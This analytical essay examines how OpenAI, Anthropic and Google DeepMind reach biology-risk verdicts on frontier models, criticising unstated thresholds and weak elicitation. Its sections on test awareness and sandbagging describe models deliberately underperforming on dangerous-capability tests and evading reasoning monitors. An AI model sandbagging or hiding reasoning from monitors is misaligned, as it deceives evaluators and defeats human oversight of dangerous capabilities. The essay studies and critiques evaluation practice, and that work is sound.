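The result is reassuring, but the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do, and an expert would steer the model, reject its dull suggestions and ask again. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what the model offers with little guidance than of what a skilled person could get out of it. It would have been useful for the same two experts to repeat it while trying as hard as they could.

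In the same card, OpenAI writes that it is "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" in biology. It is developing four representative scenarios to help analyse the threats and plan safeguards. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so preparing now could shorten the halt. The preparation also suggests that OpenAI doesn't find the current scores very reassuring in the long term.

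### Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's decisions rely more on people. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic determined that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". The company found modest gains over earlier models, but also weak ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In its view, such a model can't replace a world-leading specialist.

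Much of this comes from expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

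No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for matching a world-leading expert. Since CB-2 is about replacing such people, a 4 seems like the natural condition for deciding that a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't commit to that or say how many experts would have to give one. Ratings of a single model already range from 0 to about 3, so a single 4 would be easy to dismiss as an outlier.

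#### A trial that points the other way

The most interesting evidence comes from a planning exercise that Anthropic held with the consultancy Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

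The special
ists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task at all without the model.

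This seems to be just what CB-2 is about, a model making up for scarce expertise, but the specialists in the exercise were not among the few hundred best in the world, and the task ended with a written plan. Every team used the model, so there was no comparison group without it. With only five teams, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten even if expertise made no difference, so no ranking could have given strong evidence that specialists do better.

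Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try to design a new or enhanced biological agent. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask it the right questions. Red-teamers reported that the model often started with overly optimistic plans and revised them as soon as someone objected. A user who didn't know when to object would keep the errors. That is less of an obstacle for the sort of team Anthropic's threshold describes, which is well resourced and includes several recent PhDs.

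#### Higher numbers in November

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and again found that the model was below CB-2. Thezvi quotes the results of two larger exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Most participants in each (13 of 16 and 14 of 16) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5.

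Assuming an eight-hour working day, the teams were about seven and a half times as fast as they would have been on their own. But speed alone doesn't count towards CB-2, which is about replacing a specialist. The quality of the work was less impressive. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overstated how new its ideas were and cited papers only superficially related to the problem.

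Thezvi compares the steady rise in the results to a frog in slowly heating water, and he isn't convinced that this method would catch a real change in time. Anthropic's list of weaknesses suggests what would have to change, such as the feasibility scores. But Anthropic doesn't state what score would reverse its verdict, so each new model can be a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold.

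#### Safeguards without the verdict

Anthropic restricts access to the more sensitive biology abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither model crossed CB-2. If a model did cross it, Anthropic would have to extend strong protections to more kinds of use. With its current restrictions, Anthropic already meets at least part of that requirement.

The public gets the same models under the name Fable, with stricter safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of biology questions that the model passed to a weaker one "sometimes comically" broad. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, though Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version.

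These restrictions reduce the danger of a mistaken verdict where ordinary users are concerned. But *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos itself, and CB-2 describes well-funded teams of biologists. The danger from such teams depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

### What a low score can hide

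Both companies' verdicts depend on models doing poorly at something. A model may do poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more time.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show how much a result can depend on how long the model runs. Staff asked Astra to break into a well-protected browser and gave it up to 64 helper agents. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to break into the official release. If OpenAI had stopped the test after a day, it would have recorded a failure. In biology, OpenAI describes the tools it gave the model for the prediction tests, but not how long the model worked or how many attempts it had.

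In the card, OpenAI says it tried various ways to elicit the model's capabilities, including different prompts and supporting software, but warns that further training could bring out more. That warning is important for any conclusion that the model lacks a capability, because a well-resourced attacker who had stolen the model could do the training.

Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions much. But its verdict relies on weaknesses the experts found, such as unoriginal ideas and poor calibration, and Anthropic says some of these may be more pronounced in the earlier version than in the model it released.

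#### Four tests with one common fault

Several low scores look much stronger than one, but only if the tests would fail for different reasons. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would still score below the line 30% of the time because of poor elicitation, and a model without it would do so 95% of the time. After one low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 7%:

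(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

If four tests were independent, four low scores would reduce the chance that the model has the ability to about 0.25%. But if the same poor prompting held the model back on all four, the last three would add almost no evidence, and the chance would stay close to 7%. For an ability that could kill millions of people, that difference would decide whether releasing the model is reasonable or reckless.

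#### Models that notice the test

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would be a shared fault of this kind, because a model that recognises tests might try less hard on every test of dangerous biology. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had already listed one limitation of its analysis of misaligned behaviour as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

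Many models presumably notice tests and still do their best, but testers would find it hard to tell if a model had failed on purpose. OpenAI checks mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and Astra can do a lot without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the card, estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take about 31 minutes of work without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the content of its written reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%.

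The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra does so. In a more reassuring experiment, OpenAI staff asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while writing software, and a monitor with full access to its reasoning caught it every time. But sandbagging might require only giving a slightly worse answer, which may be much easier than hiding a long calculation.

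### The suspicion about GPT-6.2

Thezvi's best explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results is sandbagging, whether or not the model made anything like a conscious choice. One of his reasons is that its scores on the High tests fell slightly. OpenAI also reports that the model showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some experiments. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests showed little change. Thezvi also sees possible signs of sandbagging in the model's answers to two other outside testers.

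None of this is conclusive. The fall was small, and on tests with about a hundred questions, a difference of a few points can easily be chance. Sequitur simulated laboratory work, so its results could differ from those of written tests because the model had improved at one and not the other. OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusals before release, which can lower scores even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming. SecureBio, which also tested a version without safeguards, found both gains and losses. The gains included a higher score than GPT-6 Astra's in virology, where a model trying to look harmless would have had good reason to do worse.

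Thezvi admits he is more worried about sandbagging in general than about these scores. His suspicion is worth testing, which OpenAI could do by training a copy of the model on similar questions. If the copy's scores jumped after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along, while a slow rise would mean the original scores probably reflected what the model could do.

A rough calculation suggests how much sandbagging would matter to a Critical verdict. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell by about a fifth. If Astra had held back by the same proportion on the prediction tests, its true score on the gene-therapy test would be about 0.65, above the line of 0.60. Its scores for the human protein and for viruses and host cells would rise to about 0.49 and 0.55, still below their lines. At least one of the four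 scores would then be above its line, and OpenAI hasn't said what it would conclude from that.

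## Why a determination may leave out its conditions

OpenAI may have decided in private what one score above its Critical lines would mean, or nobody there may have settled the question. Either way, readers of the system card see a verdict without a condition. Both cases could be called an unstated threshold, but they are different problems. A threshold is undisclosed if the developer has set it but not published it, and undefined if nobody has set it.

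A company may leave the threshold out of a determination because it hasn't published the threshold or because it never set one. Suppose a model correctly answers 62 of 100 questions about why yeast cultures die, and the company announces that the result is no cause for concern. If a memo from last spring set the threshold at 70, the announcement follows from the memo, and the company could show the memo to an auditor or publish the number in an afternoon. If no memo exists, the staff looked at 62 and felt comfortable with it. They may have been right, but an auditor would have nothing to compare the score with, and the company would need to do research to set a threshold.

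### A laboratory test with no line

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports a test for which OpenAI has not yet defined a threshold of concern. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out. According to the passages that Turner quotes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from its mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started. OpenAI then adds, "We do not yet have an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift."

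The missing cutoff matters because one way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a biological threat without human intervention, and this simulation comes much closer to that than the four prediction tests do. Sequitur found large improvements, but without a cutoff, readers can't tell whether those improvements brought the model near a level that would worry OpenAI.

OpenAI was right to state the gap openly, since readers now know that it isn't withholding a number. The gap is also understandable. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have, so it's hard to tell how much real danger a simulated success represents. But OpenAI could get a reference point by putting trained technicians through the same simulation and counting how many finish. SecureBio already compares models with experts in this way on its knowledge tests. The comparison would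 show whether the model could do a technician's job, though not how dangerous it was.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework doesn't give the values of its alert thresholds, the early warnings set below its critical levels, and its reports on Gemini models don't give them for biology either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming, followed by a "holistic, expert-led decision" based on all of them. It gives neither the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks nor the size of the "safety margin" built into the company's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, also explains the CBRN verdict only in words.

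The table shows how the CBRN verdicts have changed.

| Model | Verdict | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert threshold reached. Critical level not ruled out at first, later judged not reached | Further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Neither reached, under a revised framework | Instructions not new or complete enough |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Unlikely to reach the critical level | No material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro |
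| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Modest average scores and a need for expert steering |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google can't rule out that the model is approaching the critical level | A significant step up in capability |

Deep Think reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro didn't, even though Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on a set of biology research questions and about the same on the virology troubleshooting test. This is probably because the threshold changed. Google DeepMind says its revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", because it is now based on the extra harm expected from a model rather than mainly on the model's abilities in isolation. The change may well be an improvement, but the company has published neither the old threshold nor the new one,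 so readers can't work out what Deep Think's result would have been under the revised framework.

The verdict on Gemini 3.7 Flash is also odd because Google DeepMind ruled out the tracked level, the lower of its two, with "reasonable confidence", even though the model set off the alert for the higher one. Google may set its alerts very early, even below the tracked level, or the experts who judged the two levels may have weighed the same evidence differently. A reader who had the values could quickly choose between these explanations.

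It isn't clear whether the biology alert threshold is undisclosed or undefined. Since Google can base an alert partly on expert assessments, there may be no number to publish. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, some of the experts got accurate and usable information about every stage of both scenarios, and Google DeepMind writes that this prompted it "to assess that the model has reached the alert threshold". That sounds more like a judgment made after seeing the results than a comparison with a fixed threshold, though the wording is compatible with both.

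Readers can infer a little more about the alert threshold in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which Google DeepMind says took it above the threshold, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. This suggests a threshold between 7 and 11. But the company also says that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold under the earlier framework, which would put the threshold at 6 or below. Either the threshold changed in cybersecurity too, or the first alert was based on something other than these 12 challenges.

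#### Verdicts inherited from another model

Google also hasn't stated where it draws the line for when a new model needs a full assessment. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind concludes from its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro that the new model is unlikely to reach a critical level either, because it found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the relevant areas. About three weeks later, Google published the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. That model was built on 3.6 Flash and set off the biology alert. The score on LABBench2, a public test of biology research tasks, had risen from 76.1% to 82.1%. Google hasn't said whether a six-point rise on such a test would count as material.

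Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* carries the verdict on 3.7 Flash over to the September model in the same way. The practice is reasonable when models come out every few weeks. Google's framework also compares each new model with the last one that went through a full assessment, so a series of small gains can't go unnoticed. But the comparison still depends on what counts as "meaningful" and "material".

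### What else can be missing

A published score line isn't enough to reconstruct a verdict. OpenAI gives a line for each of its four High tests but no rule for combining the results. Google's verdict on Gemini 3.7 Flash has the same gap within a single test, because the company relied on the experts' average score even though some of them did much better. Suppose ten experts question a model, and three get answers that score 9 out of 10 for usefulness while the other seven get answers that score 3. The average is only 4.8, but an attacker would only need to be as good at prompting as the best three. Google DeepMind partly answers this by noting that the model needed explicit steering from an expert, but it doesn't say how many experts succeeded or what average would have been too high.

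A determination may also leave out the test conditions, which may decide the score. Anthropic gave some of them for the genetic sequence test on which it compares its models with 57 specialists. People could spend two to three hours on the task. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a two-hour budget for using tools and an allowance of one million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, prices those tokens at $50 and the specialists' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The gap may be larger, since two to three hours at those wages cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, although the $50 leaves out the processor that the model could use. The critics agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold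 for novel weapons. They could raise this doubt about the test only because Anthropic had published the conditions. If it had published just the score, readers would have mistaken the effect of a small budget for a weakness in the model.

A company's score cutoff is separate from the result that would have changed its determination. The company might set the cutoff at 70 but plan to overrule it if its experts were unimpressed, in which case it should say what the experts would have had to see. Anthropic did not say this for Mythos 5.2, as thezvi complained.

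A determination may also leave out when the developer set the pass mark. OpenAI says it began work on its new Critical tests before it started testing GPT-6 Astra, which is reassuring, but a company can start building a test long before it chooses the pass mark.

Finally, a card may leave out disagreement inside the company. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold. Readers can't tell from this whether everyone was slightly unsure or a minority was sure of the opposite. Anthropic did publish how far apart its outside experts' ratings were. The critics note that only three people rated the model's help with chemical weapons. When three raters disagree sharply, one change of mind can move the median from one end of the scale to the other, so readers learn more from the spread than from the median.

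### Which reasons justify which omissions

#### Information hazard

Some biological detail is dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the two pandemic experts' specific findings on GPT-6.2 Astra because these might draw attention to harmful ideas, but it published their overall verdict. That seems like the right choice. The same reason justifies withholding test questions, answers and transcripts, and probably scores for each stage of making a weapon, since an attacker could learn from them where the model is most useful.

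Publishing a pass mark is seldom hazardous. OpenAI has published the 80% pass mark for its tacit knowledge set while keeping the 60 questions secret, and the figure reveals no biology. Disclosing the date of a pass mark or the existence of a dispute isn't hazardous either. When a condition is too dangerous to publish, a company can show it to an outsider. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body and including that body's statement in the model report. Anthropic has tried something like this. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* lists a SecureBio review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind.

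#### Tuning to the line

A company might also fear that a known cutoff would become a target. Staff could choose the version of a model that scores just below it, or stop trying new prompts once the score gets close. There are precedents outside biology. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests and note that AI companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. A developer trying to avoid new safeguards would want a low score rather than the high scores those AI companies wanted.

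The people best placed to tune a model to score just below a cutoff work for the company, and they may know the cutoff even if the public doesn't. Keeping it secret from the public doesn't stop them, and it makes them harder to catch, because nobody outside can see that the score fell just short. The risk of such tuning is a good reason to keep the test questions out of training data and to keep the cutoff from the staff who train the model. It could even justify withholding the cutoff until after the release, but not permanently.

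If the threshold score appeared in its training data, the model itself could aim below it. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can do worse when asked to. But a model could also do badly to look harmless without knowing the threshold.

#### Immature science

Researchers don't know which scores correspond to which dangers, and this best explains why Sequitur's test has no defined threshold. A developer using a new test may need to see a few results before it can say whether 70 out of 100 is a high score. It is therefore reasonable for a company to leave the threshold undefined the first time it uses a test.

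This excuse has become less convincing over time. In January 2024, after its trial with GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the field needed more research into which scores "indicate a meaningful increase in risk". Almost three years later, it gives much the same reason for not setting a cutoff. But it has published provisional cutoffs for its prediction tests, warning that it expected to change them, which shows that provisional cutoffs are possible.

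Immature science doesn't justify leaving out anything else on the list. If nobody is sure what a score means, readers need the test conditions and the disagreements even more, because they have no other way to judge how fragile the verdict is.

#### Holistic judgment

Google says in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A panel that weighs tests, interviews and trials together may have no formula to publish, and forcing it to adopt one could make its decisions worse. This justifies leaving out a binding rule for combining the evidence.

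People who judge holistically can still say what would change their minds. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a crackle in the lungs can add that a clear X-ray would make her reconsider. Google DeepMind partly did this for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It gave modest averages and the need for steering as its reasons, which implied that a model with high averages that needed no steering would get a different verdict. It would only have to add how high the averages must be, and what it would do if a model met only one condition.

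Holistic judgment also depends on who is judging. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one whose leaders only want to look safe. He thinks the three major developers' decisions have been reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, yet he had no way to interpret many of its scores.

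#### Release deadlines

McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often produce a model report together under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Sometimes the whole report is late. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had launched the model in late March without the safety report that critics said it had promised to the US government and at an international summit. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash included the verdicts on the model, but Google DeepMind said only that the full safety report would follow "shortly". However, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, now has an entry for nearly every variant of Gemini 3.

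A developer facing a deadline can reasonably publish a short model card first and a longer report later. The card should still state the cutoff for the test results, because the cutoff should be set before testing and takes one sentence to state. If staff ran out of time to set a cutoff or to resolve a disagreement about the results, the developer should say how many days they had, because a determination reached in three days deserves less trust than the same one reached in three weeks.

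#### Legal and competitive exposure

Anthropic gave two reasons for blacking out text in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The text could be misused, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires weighing commercial harm against public benefit, and the result differs from item to item. A detailed account of how staff got the best performance out of a model could help a rival and interest few readers. A pass mark would be almost useless to a rival, and publishing it would have a large public benefit.

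Lawyers may worry about publishing a pass mark, because a regulator or plaintiff could use a definite figure such as 54% against the company more easily than a word like "meaningful". This helps explain why a company would leave the figure out, but it is a weak justification, since the purpose of publishing a pass mark is to make the company answerable. The justification is stronger when only one company publishes a pass mark and so runs more legal risk than its vaguer competitors. Requiring every company to publish one would address that problem.

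### Whether a verdict without conditions commits anyone

Critics can turn these omissions into a general argument that a safety framework with unstated conditions is empty. It runs as follows.

1. A developer's duties start only when the developer itself decides that a model has reached the threshold.
2. If the developer hasn't stated which results would lead to that decision, no result obliges it to decide that way.
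3. A promise binds only if something could happen that would oblige the developer to act.
4. So the developer has committed itself to nothing.

The first premise is mostly true of the extra safeguards at OpenAI and Google, but not of everything in their frameworks. Google has to analyse the risk and prepare a response when a model sets off an alert, even without a determination. The same is true of OpenAI's early work on safeguards, Anthropic's duty to maintain its protections, and the promises to run tests and publish results, none of which depend on a determination.

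The second premise is too strong because a word's ordinary meaning still decides extreme cases. Suppose that in a good trial, 5 out of 100 novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for making a known threat without the model, and 60 out of 100 succeed with it. A company that had promised to act on "meaningful" help to novices would plainly contradict itself if it announced that this help wasn't meaningful. In California, it might also be making a misleading statement. The premise is much closer to the truth when only 9% succeed with the model and the trial is small. It is entirely true of Sequitur's simulation, because no score on it would oblige OpenAI to do anything.

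The third premise is sound if the triggering event does not have to be defined by a number. Someone who promises to drive carefully, without naming a speed, still breaks the promise by racing past a school.

Frameworks like these therefore commit a developer only to following certain procedures and to acting when the evidence is overwhelming. They leave the developer almost free to decide when the evidence is less clear and reasonable people would disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold. Many of the contested models will be in this middle range, because companies release a new model as soon as they can defend doing so.

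#### When a vague promise binds more widely

One good argument for leaving conditions unstated is that a number can be much easier to evade than a word. Suppose a company promises stricter safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a certain test. Its next model scores 74%, but novices who try it get a great deal of help in a way the test doesn't cover. The company has kept its promise and can release the model without the stricter safeguards. If it had promised to act on "meaningful help", it would have to justify the release. A number can also be set badly, like the upper cutoff in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which may have been impossible to reach.

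The case of Gemini 3.7 Flash gives the reply some support. Its average red-teaming scores were modest, so a numerical alert based on the average might well not have triggered. Google DeepMind raised the alert because a few experts had done much better than the rest, and it was free to act on that.

A broad promise needs someone other than its maker to apply it. "Drive carefully" works as a legal standard because a court decides afterwards whether a driver was careful, and drivers can look up earlier cases. In a biology determination, however, the company applies its own wording to its own model after seeing the model's score.

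If a company draws its line after seeing the score, the verdict can lose nearly all its information. Suppose 80% of dangerous models would score above 50 on some test, compared with 10% of harmless ones. If the company fixed its line at 50 in advance, a score below it is evidence that the model is harmless, because harmless models are four and a half times as likely as dangerous ones to score below 50 (90% compared with 20%). If the company waits for the score and then draws the line just above it, every model falls below the line, dangerous or not, so readers learn nothing from the verdict. The score is still informative, so a company that publishes it and hides the line does less damage than one that publishes only the verdict.

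Nobody has shown that a developer has changed a biology threshold to suit a model. Google announced its revised framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, and gave a reason for the change. But its reports don't give a value for the alert threshold before or after the change, so even if Google didn't adjust the threshold to suit the model, it can't use them to prove that.

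The defenders' reply is a good argument against relying on a number alone, but a weaker one for having no number, because a company can commit to a number and still consider other evidence. It could write that it will treat any model scoring above 70% as having reached the threshold, and that it may do the same for a model scoring below 70% if other evidence points that way. The company could not then decide that a model scoring 71% was below the threshold without breaking its commitment. The defenders might answer that staff under pressure would soon treat 70% as the only thing that counts and stop looking for other evidence. That could happen, but outsiders could at least quote the published commitment if it did.

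## How outsiders can check a determination

A published commitment is of little use to outsiders who can't tell whether the developer's determination fits the evidence. The easiest check, open to anyone, is to read the system card. Some researchers can also rerun the tests, a few organisations test models before release, and a handful of outsiders now work inside the companies. Most of the people with the deepest access study risks other than biology, so more access doesn't always mean a better check on biology determinations.

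### Reading the card

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, works as a checklist for this kind of reading. Its 28 criteria cover six topics: the threat a test is meant to represent (three criteria), the questions and marking (nine), how testers drew out the model's ability (three), the model's results (three), the human or other baseline (five), and the conclusions (five). Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so no single test has to meet all 28.

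A grader marks each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (half a point) or not satisfied (no points). To get the half point, a card must include everything on a stated minimum list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

A full score on STREAM would not mean that a model is safe. A company could run a poor test, draw the wrong conclusion and still earn every point by describing both thoroughly, though readers would then have the information to spot the mistake. STREAM also covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI considers automatically scored benchmarks the only biology results in system cards that readers can clearly interpret. But Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on experts' ratings and planning exercises, so STREAM would be little help in checking it.

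#### Three demands applied to GPT-6 Astra

The most useful criteria for checking a verdict are whether the developer states which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether it explains what would have changed its conclusion, and whether outsiders have confirmed anything it withholds. The GPT-6 Astra card meets some of these criteria better than others.

A developer should state whether a test can give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and which scores would count as strong evidence. It should also justify those scores and disclose whether it chose them before or after the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks a skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill.

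OpenAI gives one cutoff score for each of Astra's biology tests and explains where most of the cutoffs came from. It doesn't state what a score below a cutoff would rule out, or whether it set the cutoffs before running the tests. It comes closest to saying what a low score would rule out when it writes that one on the human protein test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". The *Preparedness Framework* explains what an indicative threshold means, but under STREAM, graders can count only what is in the card. A lenient grader might give half a point.

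The gap affects how much weight readers should give Astra's adjusted 45% on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI regards any score under 54% as strong evidence that the skill is missing, this result conflicts with the other three. If OpenAI requires a score under 30%, there is no conflict and readers can mostly ignore the result.

The second demand is that the developer state which results would have led to a different conclusion. For full marks, it must also say whether it registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample passage in which a company lists five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk level, and sends the list to the British and American government institutes before testing.

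OpenAI partly meets this demand for its High verdict by naming laboratory studies as evidence that might change it, though those studies could only lower the verdict. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, it is especially important to state what would have led to a higher verdict, which for Astra means Critical. OpenAI reports that none of the four Critical results is above its line, but doesn't state whether one result above the line would have been enough. It also doesn't mention registering any conditions. If a grader could score the two verdicts separately, half a point for High and nothing for Critical would be fair.

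OpenAI wouldn't have to follow a formula to meet this demand, because the same paper suggests that developers register only an indicative set of results and revise their interpretation if they get new information.

Under the third demand, a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing marks if an independent body has seen them and makes a statement about them. OpenAI provides no sample question from the tacit knowledge set, not even a redacted one, and no statement from an outsider who has checked the 60 questions. The card includes results from SecureBio, but these come from SecureBio's own tests, so they don't show whether OpenAI's are sound. A two-sentence statement from an outside virologist who had read all 60 questions and agreed with the answer key would fill most of this gap.

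#### Published gradings

The published STREAM gradings cover three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were each met by at least one report, though only eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, full details of how testers elicited the model's ability, and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

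In most cases two analysts graded each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements as a group. They sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so a grading by someone else would be a useful check. The gradings are more than a year old, and the analysts had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

Small details of how a test is run can change what its result means. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, but OpenAI had used an easier format in which each question has one right answer. When SecureBio ran its own all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who knew about the format would have had a reason to doubt that the two models were equally good at virology.

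#### An early case: o1-preview

Luca Righetti, one of the three graders, had already checked a determination through careful reading. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and rated it "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company reasoned that creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that its models couldn't replace. A month later, Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the test results didn't clearly establish this.

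OpenAI had relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti reasoned that the tests would support OpenAI's verdict if o1-preview clearly failed them and they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with internet search |
| Tacit knowledge set | 69.1% (near-final version) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios, on planning how to copy and join DNA | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

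The model was clearly behind experts only on Cloning Scenarios. But that test's questions are hard, taking experts 10 to 60 minutes each, so a model could fail it and still be a good laboratory coach. OpenAI's card didn't include the experts' score on ProtocolQA, which Righetti found in the test creators' paper.

He also noticed that four of the five models OpenAI compared on Cloning Scenarios had scored exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. He says the test has 41 questions. No whole number of right answers out of 41 comes to 39.4%, but 13 out of 33 does, so OpenAI may have used only part of the test. Averaging several runs could also produce the figure. OpenAI could have settled this by stating how many questions and runs it used.

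Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview had reached the High threshold, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could. Reading a card can usually show only that the argument for a verdict is weak, not that the verdict is wrong. Some of the missing evidence might have helped OpenAI's case. OpenAI now gives 80% as the experts' consensus score on the tacit knowledge set, and if the questions haven't changed, o1-preview scored 11 points below that.

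OpenAI's reporting has since improved on the points he raised, and its Astra card gives an expert score for all four High tests.

### Running the tests again

Most of the biology test scores are difficult for a reader to reproduce. Two of OpenAI's four High tests use unpublished material, and the VCT belongs to SecureBio. The big developers have run versions of the VCT, but the public can't simply download the questions and check OpenAI's figure.

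SecureBio restricts access to its test questions to keep them out of training data. It forbids companies from training on its tests and keeps some questions that it shares with nobody. If a model did much better on the shared questions than on the reserved ones, it would probably have seen the shared ones before. A reader with only the published score couldn't detect this.

#### SecureBio's dashboard

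Everyone else can use SecureBio's public dashboard, which tracks models' scores on its tests. Its scores often differ from those in system cards, partly because SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses to answer and OpenAI doesn't.

The marking doesn't explain the whole gap. With refusals left out, OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra on the VCT still come to about two points more than SecureBio's 57.8%. The remainder could come from different snapshots of the model, different settings or chance. A gap of two or three points between the dashboard and a card therefore doesn't show that anyone misreported a score, though a gap of 20 points would be worth asking about.

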